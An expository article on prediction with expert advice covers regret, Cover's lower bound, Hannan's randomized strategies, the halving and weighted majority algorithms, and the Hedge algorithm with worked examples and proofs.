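# Prediction with expert advice as learning without a correct model

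## What does it mean to predict with expert advice?

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of learning theory that studies how to make a long series of forecasts or decisions using several sources of advice, without knowing beforehand which sources are good. Each source is called an expert, whether or not it has any skill. An expert can be a meteorologist, a statistical model, a rule such as "tomorrow will be like today", or a constant. After each forecast, the learner finds out what happened. The goal is to keep the learner's total loss close to that of the best expert over the same series, for every possible series of events.

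For the same task, classical statistics assumes that a stable random process produces the data, estimates the properties of that process from past observations, and derives forecasts from the estimates. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), a textbook on the subject, drops this assumption. The sequence may come from a deterministic mechanism, a random one, or an opponent who reacts to the forecasts. Without an assumed random process, there is no expected error to minimise, so the learner's performance is measured against that of the experts.

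### Rounds, losses and regret

The protocol repeats four steps in each round t = 1, ..., T, with N experts:

1. Every expert i announces a forecast f(i,t).
2. The learner, having seen all N forecasts, announces its own forecast p(t).
3. The outcome y(t) appears.
4. The learner and every expert each incur a loss, a number that measures how badly the forecast fitted the outcome.

The learner may use everything it saw in earlier rounds, including each expert's record. It otherwise knows nothing about the experts or where the outcomes come from. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi let the environment choose the advice as well as the outcomes, so any guarantee has to hold even when the advice is bad. The number of experts doesn't have to be finite. The method in *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023) builds a new prediction rule at every step and adds it to the set of experts.

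Three loss functions are common when the outcome y is 0 or 1 and the forecast p is the probability that y = 1. The absolute loss is |p − y| and the squared loss is (p − y)². The log loss is −ln p if y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0, so it is infinite if the forecaster gave the actual outcome probability zero. For a learner that must predict either 0 or 1, the 0-1 loss counts mistakes.

In this invented example, the experts give the probability of rain on each of five days, and the learner simply averages their forecasts.

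| Round | Outcome (1 = rain) | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total absolute loss | | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Total squared loss | | 1.40 | 1.25 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Total log loss | | 3.89 | 3.47 | 1.59 | 2.61 |

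The learner's regret, or external regret in full, is its own total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert on the same sequence:

R(T) = Σ loss(p(t), y(t)) − min over i of Σ loss(f(i,t), y(t)).

Expert C is the best of the three here, so the regret is 0.7 in absolute loss, 0.43 in squared loss and 1.02 in log loss. The choice of loss affects the ranking of the experts as well as the scale. Absolute loss ranks A above B, but squared loss and log loss rank B above A because they penalize A heavily for giving rain a probability of 0.8 on two dry days.

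*Freezing and Sleeping* (2010) defines log loss for any set of outcomes and points out that a forecaster who minimises it maximises the probability given to what happens. Over several rounds, the probabilities multiply and the losses add. Expert C gave this run of weather a probability of about 0.205, and the learner gave it about 0.074. The regret of 1.02 is the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities.

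A learner is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round tends to zero. This must hold uniformly over all sequences of outcomes and advice. Regret can be negative, because a learner that combines several experts may beat them all.

Regret compares the learner with the best *single* expert because no algorithm can keep up with the best choice in each round. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, explain regret through a client who buys a prediction algorithm and later complains that some simple alternative would have had a lower loss. To see why the alternative has to be simple, suppose there are N actions, and in each round the action to which the learner gives the lowest probability has loss 0 and all the others have loss 1. The lowest probability is at most 1/N, so the learner's expected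 loss over T rounds is at least T(1 − 1/N), while picking the best action in every round would give a loss of 0. With ten actions, the learner falls behind by at least 0.9 in every round.

### Converging to the truth, or keeping up

A Bayesian learner starts with a class of models of the world and a prior, which gives each model a probability, and shifts probability towards the models that forecast well. The situation is realizable if the class contains the true process that generates the data, and the class is misspecified if it does not. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if the prior gives the true process any positive probability, the learner's forecasts will match the true ones in the long run. A no-regret learner is guaranteed only to predict about as well on average as the best expert in the long run, but this guarantee holds for every sequence, whatever process generated it.

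Coin flips show how the two promises differ. Take a Bayesian learner who assumes the flips are independent with some fixed bias and starts by treating all biases as equally likely. Its forecasts follow Laplace's rule: after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads next time is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* tries this learner on three sequences. On flips of a real biased coin, the forecast converges to the bias. On a sequence that strictly alternates heads and tails, it settles at one half, which is wrong about every flip but is the closest any fixed bias can get. The third sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. On this sequence the forecast never settles. At the end of each long block, it gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that has just been coming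 up, and the next block contains only the other side.

The learner can still keep up with the best expert on the doubling blocks. Here each possible bias is an expert, and forecasts are scored by log loss. A fixed bias gives the same probability to all K sequences with h heads in T flips, so it can give each at most 1/K. A learner using Laplace's rule gives each exactly 1/((T + 1)K). The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the best fixed bias by at most ln(T + 1), on this sequence and on every other. After a million flips the gap is at most 14. This bound only compares the learner with the best fixed bias, and no fixed bias forecasts the doubling blocks well.

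Bayesian learning can be seen as prediction with expert advice, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment. Each hypothesis is an expert, and its current probability is the learner's trust in it. Bayes' rule then guarantees that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most ln(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior probability of h, whether or not any hypothesis is true. A Bayesian learner therefore has both guarantees when one of its hypotheses is true, but only this weaker one when none is.

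### Why a small learner should expect to be wrong

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the world is normally not realizable for a learner that is part of it. An exact model of the world would have to include the learner, and therefore every detail of the model itself. The learner cannot store even one such model, let alone the many candidates that Bayesian updating is supposed to narrow down.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have reached a similar view from practice. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes up the "big world hypothesis" of Javed and Sutton (2024), which holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" and can neither perceive the whole state of the world nor represent the best action for every state.

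Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They represent the agent as a finite machine running inside a larger computation that applies the same local rule everywhere and can simulate any algorithm. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and its eight neighbours. They prove that such a machine faces an environment with infinitely many possible states and sees only part of it. A bigger agent would still see only part, because the environment always has more capacity than anything it contains.

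Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might have room to store the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, but lack the computing power to work out what follows. Bayesian updating needs each hypothesis to give a probability for the next observation, so a learner that cannot compute what a model predicts cannot tell how much credit the model deserves.

A reader's comment on the essay about Bayesianism raises a cleverer case. Suppose a hidden function labels every network the learner submits with either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Nobody knows a feasible way to compute either one for large networks in general. Yet the learner can identify the function with one query, by submitting n points that are all connected to each other. The label will be n for the first function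 and 1 for the second. So a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. The reply under the essay is that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is both feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right for a learner studying the physical world, but the reader's objection still holds for narrow tasks with a short list of candidate rules.

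When outcomes depend on forecasts, there may be no correct forecast, even for a learner with unlimited capacity. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a mapmaker who must draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route, so any map the mapmaker draws will be wrong.

### Cover's example

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover showed that an adversary who chooses the outcomes can keep a deterministic learner's average regret from shrinking to zero. *Agnostic Online learnability* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2008) gives a short proof. One expert always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and the loss is the 0-1 loss. Because the learner is deterministic, its past observations fix its next prediction, so the adversary can choose the opposite outcome in every round. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes.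 At least half of the outcomes are the same symbol, and the expert that always predicts that symbol has made at most T/2 mistakes. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, and its average regret per round is at least one half.

A learner that predicts whichever symbol has been more frequent so far, and 0 in a tie, can be wrong in every round. If the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, it predicts 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and makes five mistakes, while the expert that always predicts 1 makes two. Any deterministic rule can be made wrong in every round, because each symbol in the sequence can be chosen to be the opposite of what the rule predicts.

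If the learner knew that one of the two experts was always right (realizability), it would make at most one mistake, because that mistake would reveal which expert to follow. Without this assumption, it can make up to T mistakes. The worst-case gap between the learner and the best expert grows with the number of experts. Blum and Mansour show that for any deterministic algorithm choosing among N actions, some sequence of losses makes it lose in all T rounds while the best action loses at most T/N times.

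If the learner draws its prediction at random and the environment must fix the outcome before seeing the draw, the environment can no longer guarantee a mistake. *Online Learning* (2019) lets the losses in round t depend on all earlier draws, but not on the current one. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) states that, without realizability, any learner with vanishing average regret must randomise if its class contains at least two different predictors.

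A randomized learner must also adjust its probabilities to the evidence. If it tosses a fair coin every time, it makes T/2 mistakes on average, even when the outcome is always 1 and one expert is perfect. Hedge, an algorithm that gives more probability to experts with smaller past losses, keeps the expected regret below √((T/2) ln N) on every sequence. With two experts and 1,000 rounds, that bound is about 19 mistakes, while Cover's construction forces a regret of at least 500 on any deterministic learner.

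A learner that may announce a number between 0 and 1 can get the same protection without randomizing. If it predicts 1 with probability p, its chance of a mistake is |p − y|, which is also the absolute loss of announcing p. Averaging the experts' predictions therefore gives the same expected loss as following an expert chosen at random with the same weights. Averaging works because the loss is convex. For a convex loss, such as the three in the table, the loss of an averaged forecast never exceeds the average of the forecasters' losses. In the rain example, the three experts' squared losses average 1.02, and the averaged forecast lost 0.84.

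### Adversaries, feedback and states

Writers in this field call the environment an adversary, even when it is something like the weather, because the guarantees must hold in the worst case. An oblivious adversary fixes all its losses before play starts. An adaptive adversary can choose losses that depend on the learner's past actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) covers both with one definition. The adversary chooses a loss function for every round in advance, and each function may take the learner's entire history of actions as input. The adversary is oblivious if every function depends only on the current action. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider the oblivious model reasonable for weather forecasting but not for the stock market.

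Cover's example needs only an oblivious adversary, because anyone who knows a deterministic algorithm can simulate it before the first round and write down a sequence that makes every prediction wrong.

Feedback can also vary. With full information, the learner sees the loss of every option after each round, as an investor sees the day's prices of all stocks, not just the ones they bought. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose, as a doctor sees how a patient responded to the treatment given but not how they would have responded to another. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A learner with bandit feedback has to sometimes try options that look worse to find out whether they are.

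Two more terms are used for problems in which actions have lasting effects. A policy is a rule that maps what the learner has observed to an action. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses a medical example to show when states matter. Treating one patient does not change the condition of the next patient, but when a doctor treats the same patient repeatedly, each treatment changes the state in which the next one begins. The doctor then has to work out the best order of treatments, even if the immediate effect of every drug is known. The expert protocol has no such states, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi wrote in 2006 that their absence had so far prevented a general theory covering both prediction and sequential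 decision problems.

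## How did the idea of no regret arise, from Hannan to weighted majority?

Two groups of researchers developed no-regret learning separately. In the 1950s, statisticians and game theorists asked how to play a game repeatedly against an opponent whose moves follow no known pattern. In the 1980s, computer scientists asked how to combine several prediction programs without knowing which of them is good. The earlier work began with the statistician James Hannan's 1957 paper "Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play."

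### Hannan's repeated game

Hannan had been a weather forecaster for the US Army in China during the Second World War. He told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, that the forecasters at one point searched old records for days like the current one and forecast whatever had usually followed. After the war he studied under Herbert Robbins, who was working on compound decision problems, in which a statistician makes many separate decisions of the same kind and cares about the total loss. If all the data arrive before the first decision, the statistician can estimate how often each state of the world occurs across all the decisions and use that estimate in every one. Robbins told Hannan that the problem was harder when decisions come one at a time and only the earlier data are available. Hannan solved this sequential version for games.

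In each round of Hannan's game, the player and an opponent choose moves from finite lists, and a known table gives the player's loss for every pair of moves. The player then sees the opponent's move and can work out the loss from each alternative. Hannan compared the player's total loss with that of the best single move, chosen with advance knowledge of how often the opponent would make each move. He called the excess "modified regret". If each of the player's moves counts as an expert, modified regret is external regret with full information.

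An obvious strategy is to follow the leader, which means playing the move that would have lost least so far. In *Strategies in Repeated Games*, Li (2008) examines how this does in "matching pennies", where the player tries to match the opponent's 0 or 1 and loses 1 for a mismatch. The two experts are "always 0" and "always 1". Breaking ties in a fixed way can make the player lose every round, as in Cover's example, so Li breaks them with a fair coin. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... the player still does badly:

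| Round | Earlier 0s and 1s | Player's move | Opponent's move | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | coin toss | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | one 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | one of each | coin toss | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | two 0s, one 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Over 1,000 rounds the player expects to lose 750, while either expert loses 500. Li reports that Gilliland and Jung proved in 2006 that follow-the-leader's regret on any sequence is half the number of rounds after which the counts of 0s and 1s are equal, plus one half if the counts are unequal at the end. Follow-the-leader therefore works well against a biased coin, because the counts eventually stop being equal. It fails when the counts keep becoming equal, which an opponent can arrange.

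### Adding noise to the record

Hannan's remedy was to add random numbers to the record of the opponent's past moves and play the best response to the altered record. The noise determines the choice when the leading actions are nearly tied, but has no effect when one is clearly ahead.

In a simple version of the method for two experts, A and B, the learner draws a random number uniformly between −√(t − 1) and √(t − 1) before round t, and follows A if A's lead (B's total loss minus A's) is greater than that number. After 100 rounds, the learner follows A with probability 0.65 if A leads by 3, and with certainty if A leads by 10 or more. On the alternating sequence, neither expert ever leads by more than 1, so its choices soon become nearly fair coin tosses. The learner's regret after 1,000 rounds is about 16, compared with 250 for follow-the-leader.

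To see why noise helps on every sequence, imagine a learner that sees the current round's losses before it chooses, and always picks the expert with the lowest total loss including that round. Hannan showed that this impossible strategy never loses more in total than the best expert. To prove this by induction, suppose it holds up to the previous round. Then the learner has so far lost no more than any expert, including the one that leads once the current round is counted. It picks that expert in the current round and takes the same loss, so its total is still no higher than the leader's.

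A real learner falls behind the imaginary one only in rounds where the new losses change the choice. In a simplified version of the argument, there are two experts with losses between 0 and 1, and the noise is a head start for one of them, drawn uniformly between −h and h.

1. The head start hurts the imaginary learner only when it favours the worse expert. That happens half the time, and the average size is then h/2, so the expected cost is at most h/4.
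2. One round moves the lead by at most 1. The chance that this carries it past the random number is at most 1/(2h), and a changed choice costs at most 1. Over T rounds, the expected cost is at most T/(2h).
3. The regret is therefore at most h/4 + T/(2h). The best choice is h = √(2T), which gives √(T/2), or about 22 mistakes in 1,000 rounds.

Small h means little noise and many changes of choice, as in follow-the-leader. With large h, the learner mostly ignores the evidence.

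Hannan's theorem covers any finite game, and Chen (1997) gives the exact statement in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*. If the opponent has m possible moves, the expected regret after T rounds is at most B√(6mT) for every sequence of opposing moves, where B is the largest difference in loss between two of the player's moves against the same opposing move. The player doesn't have to know T in advance. In matching pennies the bound is about 110 after 1,000 rounds, which is loose, but the bound divided by the number of rounds approaches zero as play continues.

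Hannan also found the best possible strategy for matching pennies with a known number of rounds, T. Li shows that its regret is close to √(T/(2π)), or 12.6 for 1,000 rounds, and no strategy can guarantee less. The strategy amounts to filling in the remaining rounds with imaginary coin flips and predicting the majority symbol of the past and imagined rounds combined. Early on, the flips outnumber the real outcomes, so the prediction is nearly random. In the last round there are no flips left, so the player follows the leader.

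Hannan measured expected loss, so he could describe the noise with a single random variable. Li points out that a player who makes actual moves needs a new draw in every round. If the player reuses one draw, its moves gradually reveal it. Li's opponent repeats a move until the player matches it, then switches. For some draws, the player then loses at least three rounds in five, while always playing the better move would lose at most half.

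### A result that others kept finding again

Hannan's theorem received little attention for decades. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, like Li, attribute this to the paper's cryptic style and notation, and Lehrer and Solan (2003) call the proof "rather complicated" in *No-Regret with Bounded Computational Capacity*. David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on games with vector payoffs also offered an easier route to the same guarantee. Luce and Raiffa cited Blackwell's proof in their 1957 book on games. Hannan had told Blackwell about his own result, and Blackwell suggested where to publish it.

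Li's thesis has a chapter on later papers in which Hannan's results appear unrecognised. Cover's 1965 study of binary sequences, the source of the example that defeats every deterministic learner, also derives the optimal randomized strategy for a known number of rounds, and this strategy is the same as Hannan's. In 1992 the information theorists Feder, Merhav and Gutman proposed a predictor that follows the majority symbol when the majority is clear and otherwise predicts at random, with probabilities that depend on how close the counts are. Li shows that this is Hannan's method with uniform noise. Chen had already shown the same for Foster and Vohra's 1993 rule for choosing between two forecasters, which is the two-expert rule described above with a choice of noise levels.

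In 2006 the *New York Times* cited the episode in an article about scientists who rediscover old results. Vohra told the newspaper it was "not obvious how you do a literature search for this result", since the papers had titles such as "On Pseudo Games" and "Universal Portfolios". Li thinks this gives the false impression that the papers all prove one theorem under different names, when several prove different but related results. That seems fair, since Blackwell's theorem, for example, covers much more than regret.

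The name "Hannan consistency" comes from game theory. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, call a strategy Hannan-consistent if the player's long-run average payoff is at least what the best fixed move would have earned against the moves the others made. They describe a family of such strategies, including smoothed versions of follow-the-leader, and note that plain follow-the-leader is not Hannan-consistent.

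Lehrer and Solan later showed that a learner needs little memory to come close to no regret. If it remembers only the last k rounds, it can keep its long-run average regret below a constant divided by √k. The basic method is to divide time into blocks and start afresh in each one. This is encouraging for a small learner in a big world, although regret is still measured only against playing the same move every round.

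### When one expert is always right

The computer scientists started from prediction and at first didn't know of Hannan's work. In 1988 DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman combined an infinite list of probabilistic models into a master forecaster that gives the data nearly as high a probability as the best model on the list does. Their method is Bayesian merging under log loss. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) noted that this method resembled their own algorithm for yes-or-no predictions, which they had first presented in 1989.

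Littlestone and Warmuth begin with the halving algorithm, a scheme that goes back to work by Barzdin and Freivalds in the early 1970s. Suppose that one of N experts never makes a mistake, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner predicts whatever the majority of the remaining experts predict, and removes every expert that turns out to be wrong. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining experts made it too. After M mistakes, therefore, at most N/2^M experts are left. The perfect expert is always among them, so

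1 ≤ N/2^M, and hence M ≤ log₂ N.

With a million experts, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence.

This is learning with a correct model. The perfect expert is the true hypothesis, and removing the others is what Bayes' rule does to hypotheses that rule out something that then happened. If no expert is perfect, removing each one that errs eventually leaves the learner with no experts. Even when one is perfect, a single wrongly recorded outcome is enough to remove it permanently.

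One repair is to bring all the experts back whenever the pool is empty. Every expert must err at least once between restarts, so if the best expert makes m mistakes, there are at most m restarts. With 16 experts, the learner makes up to 5 mistakes each time the pool empties, so it could make 504 mistakes when the best expert makes 100. But each restart erases the experts' records, so an expert that has been wrong 50 times gets the same vote as one that has been wrong once.

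### Weighted majority

The weighted majority algorithm keeps every expert but reduces the influence of those that make mistakes. Each expert starts with weight 1. The learner adds up the weights behind each answer and predicts the answer with the larger total. The learner then halves the weight of each expert that was wrong.

The mistake bound comes from following the total weight W, which starts at N. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of W was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so W falls to at most 3/4 of its previous value. In the other rounds W cannot rise. After M mistakes, W is at most N(3/4)^M. If the best expert has made m mistakes, its own weight is (1/2)^m, and W cannot be smaller than that. So

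(1/2)^m ≤ N(3/4)^M.

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives M log₂(4/3) ≤ m + log₂ N, or

M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ N).

In the case of 16 experts and a best expert with 100 mistakes, the bound is 250, about half of what restarting allows.

The lecture notes *Learning with Experts*, by Sauerwald, run the weighted majority algorithm on an example with three experts and ten rounds. The experts make four, three and six mistakes, and the learner makes five, well below the bound of 11 for this case. In the third round, the second expert outvotes the other two because it has made no mistakes, while the first has made one and the third has made two. The halving algorithm would have had no experts left after the fourth round.

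Littlestone and Warmuth allow any factor β between 0 and 1 in place of one half. The same argument then gives

M ≤ (ln N + m ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

Setting β = 0 gives the halving algorithm back. The best factor depends on how good the best expert turns out to be, as the bounds for 16 experts show:

| Factor β | Best expert makes 0 mistakes | 10 mistakes | 1,000 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halving) | 4 | no bound | no bound |
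| 0.5 | 9 | 33 | 2,419 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 74 | 2,108 |

A harsh penalty finds a perfect expert quickly, but a mild one avoids overreacting to the errors of an expert that is only fairly good.

The factor also has a Bayesian reading. Suppose a Bayesian learner believes that one expert gives the right answer except for random slips, which occur with probability ε in each round. An expert with m mistakes in T rounds then gets a weight proportional to ε^m (1 − ε)^(T − m), which is the same as (ε/(1 − ε))^m up to a constant. Halving the weights corresponds to ε = 1/3, and the halving algorithm to ε = 0. The bound holds even if this belief is false and an adversary makes the experts' mistakes come in long runs. The halving proof assumes a perfect expert, which guarantees that at least one expert is left. The weighted majority proof relies instead on the best expert's remaining weight, which is positive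 on any sequence. The bound on the learner's mistakes now grows with the best expert's m, so a learner without a correct model is guaranteed to do well only if one of its experts does.

The result is consistent with Blum and Mansour's theorem that a deterministic learner choosing among N actions can lose every round while the best action loses only one round in N. Their proof uses an adversary that penalizes only the action the learner has just chosen, which is impossible with yes-or-no predictions because all experts who gave the same wrong answer are wrong together. A weighted vote therefore errs only when experts holding at least half the weight err too. Follow-the-leader ignores the other experts' answers, and Blum and Mansour's bound for it is Nm + N − 1 mistakes when the best expert makes m, or 1,615 in the example with 16 experts and m = 100.

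Littlestone and Warmuth extend the method in several ways. An expert can itself be a learning algorithm, so the method can be used to choose an algorithm's settings. The performance of an algorithm called Winnow, for example, depends on a parameter that the user may not know. For a problem with 1,000 inputs, one can run eleven copies with the parameter set to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and let them vote. For an infinite list of experts, they give expert number i a starting weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that log₂(i(i + 1)) replaces log₂ N in the bound. Expert number 1,000 then adds about 20 to the sum in brackets. In another variant, the algorithm stops cutting a weight that has fallen below a fixed fraction of the average. An expert that did badly early on can then recover quickly, so the learner can adapt when the best expert changes from time to time. Each change adds a number of mistakes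 proportional to log N.

### From mistakes to regret

Weighted majority is still not a no-regret learner. As β approaches 1, the multiple of m in the bound falls towards 2 but not below it. If the best expert is wrong in a tenth of the rounds, the learner may be wrong in a fifth of them, so its regret can grow in proportion to T. Cover's example shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore add a randomized version, which predicts 1 with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind 1. Setting β close enough to 1 brings its long-run rate of mistakes as close as desired to the best expert's.

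Others soon extended the idea to different losses. In 1990 Vovk's aggregating strategies handled a large class of loss functions, and for some of them the regret is at most a constant times ln N, however long the sequence. In the 1990s Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors studied absolute loss. They found the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret for a known number of rounds T, but it requires minimising a function defined through all the remaining rounds, so they also designed a simpler weighting method. Its regret is at most √((T/2) ln(N + 1)) + ½ log₂(N + 1), which is about 36 for ten experts and 1,000 rounds. In 1995 Freund and Schapire generalised weighted majority to any losses between 0 and 1 with an algorithm called Hedge, which uses only the losses and doesn't need predictions or outcomes.

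Chen connected the two lines in 1997 by applying Hannan's method to Freund and Schapire's problem. With N experts, the opponent's possible moves become all 2^N patterns of 0 and 1 losses, and Hannan's theorem gives a regret of at most √(6 · 2^N · T). For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, that is about 2,480, which is useless because no learner can lose more than 1,000. Hedge's bound is about 34. Hannan's bound is so much larger mostly because of the translation rather than the noise, since it depends on the number of moves open to the opponent, while Hedge's depends on the number of experts. Li reports that Gilliland and Hannan later proved good bounds for perturbed strategies directly in the expert setting.

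## How does the Hedge algorithm keep up with the best expert?

Follow-the-leader does badly because it always follows the expert in the lead, however small that lead is. Blum and Mansour first consider a partial fix, which splits the probability equally among all the experts tied for the lead. For losses of 0 or 1, this learner's expected loss is at most (1 + ln N) times the best expert's loss, plus ln N. With 16 experts and a best expert that makes 100 mistakes, the bound is about 380 expected mistakes, compared with a bound of 1,615 for follow-the-leader. But an expert one mistake behind still gets no probability, and the learner can lose heavily when only one or two experts are in the lead. Hedge instead reduces an expert's probability gradually as it falls behind.

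### The algorithm

Hedge has one setting, the learning rate η > 0. Every expert starts with weight 1. In each round the learner does three things:

1. It follows expert i with probability p(i) = w(i)/W, where w(i) is the expert's weight and W is the sum of all the weights.
2. It sees the loss of every expert, a number between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × that expert's loss).

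An expert with total loss L therefore has weight exp(−ηL). If η is 0.1, an expert whose total loss is 10 higher than the leader's has 37% of the leader's weight, and one whose loss is 50 higher has 0.7%. If the loss is convex, the learner can use the probabilities p(i) to average the experts' forecasts instead of picking one expert at random.

In the earlier example of five rainy and dry days, Hedge with η = 1 has a total absolute loss of 1.96, compared with 2.0 for the plain average and 1.3 for Expert C, the best expert. Five rounds are too few for Hedge to improve much on the plain average, but by the end it gives C a probability of 0.59.

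*Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) describes the same weights as the solution to a trade-off. Of all the ways to divide probability among the experts, they minimize the expected total past loss plus 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting probabilities, which measures how far the weights have moved from them. A small η keeps the weights near the starting probabilities. With log loss and η = 1, the rule is Bayes' rule.

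### The proof

Let H be Hedge's total expected loss after T rounds and L* the total loss of the best expert. Then, for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1,

H ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

As with weighted majority, the proof follows the total weight W. This is the version in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi:

1. At the end, the best expert alone has weight exp(−ηL*), so W is at least exp(−ηL*).
2. In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the average of exp(−η × loss) over the experts, weighted by Hedge's probabilities. A lemma of Hoeffding's states that for any random quantity X between 0 and 1, the average of exp(−ηX) is at most exp(−η × mean of X + η²/8). Here the mean is the learner's expected loss in that round.
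3. W starts at N. Multiplying the factors for all T rounds shows that W ends no higher than N exp(−ηH + η²T/8).
4. Therefore exp(−ηL*) ≤ N exp(−ηH + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound.

The η²/8 in Hoeffding's lemma accounts for differences among the experts' losses. If all the experts had the same loss in a round, the average in step 2 would be exactly exp(−η × loss). When their losses differ, the average is larger than exp(−η × average loss) by a factor whose logarithm is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the losses, and the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4.

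No step depends on where the losses come from or on whether any expert is good. The term (ln N)/η is the cost of starting with the weight spread over N experts, and a large η makes it small. The term ηT/8 is the cost of reacting to differences that may be noise, and a small η makes that small. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the regret is then at most √((T/2) ln N). For T = 10,000 rounds:

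| Experts | Best η | Regret at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 107 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 186 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.105 | 263 | 2.6% |

Going from 10 experts to 1,000 adds only 79 to the bound, because ln N rises from 2.3 to 6.9. Computation grows in proportion to the number of experts, since the learner has to update every weight in every round. The choice of η doesn't have to be exact. With ten experts, an η that is twice or half the best value raises the bound from 107 to 134, but a tenfold error raises it to 542.

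These figures are for expected loss. A learner that draws an expert at random in each round can lose more than expected, but over 10,000 rounds there is a 99% chance that the excess is no more than 152.

### Coin-flipping experts

Hedge's bound is close to the best possible. Suppose that every outcome is a fair coin toss, and that each expert also predicts by tossing a coin. Any learner makes T/2 mistakes on average, and so does each expert, but the expert that turns out best has been lucky. An expert's number of mistakes is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of (√T)/2. When N is large, the luckiest of N experts is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than average. The learner therefore makes about √((T/2) ln N) more mistakes than the best expert on average, which matches Hedge's bound. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi conclude that no algorithm can have a smaller bound that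 holds for all N and T.

With fewer experts, Hedge's guarantee is further above the regret that coin flips force on any algorithm. The luckiest of ten experts is about 1.54 standard deviations better than average, so over 10,000 rounds the coin flips force a regret of about 77, while Hedge guarantees a regret of at most about 107. With 1,000 experts, the figures are about 162 and 186.

This example has nothing to learn and no adversary. Even someone who knew that all the coins were fair would expect the same regret. Regret of order √T can therefore come from the best expert's luck rather than from an error the learner could have avoided.

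In a very short game, regret can be a much larger fraction of T. Blum and Mansour describe a case where, each round, a random half of the experts that have been perfect so far lose 1, as do all the experts that have already made a mistake. With 1,024 experts and nine rounds, two experts finish without a mistake, but any learner has an expected loss of at least 4.5.

### Choosing η without knowing the future

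The best η depends on T, which the learner may not know. One solution is to divide time into periods, each twice as long as the one before, and restart Hedge in each period with the best η for its length. This "doubling trick" multiplies the bound by at most 3.41, raising it to 366 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds. Restarting also discards the record of each expert's past losses. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi get a smaller bound by keeping that record and lowering η gradually, using √(8 ln N / t) in round t. The regret is then at most 2√((T/2) ln N) + √((ln N)/8), or 215 in the same example.

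With many experts, even the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, cite a recent algorithm by Cai and colleagues that doesn't require T in advance. At every time t, its regret is at most √((t/2) ln N) times a factor that approaches 1 as N grows.

A learner can also do much better than √T if one of the experts is nearly always right. The proof above charges η/8 for every round, including rounds in which no expert loses anything and the weights don't change. A different inequality avoids this. For x between 0 and 1, exp(−ηx) is at most 1 − (1 − e^(−η))x, because the curve lies below the straight line joining its ends. In each round, W therefore loses at least a share (1 − e^(−η)) × the learner's loss. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and gives

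H ≤ (ηL* + ln N)/(1 − e^(−η)).

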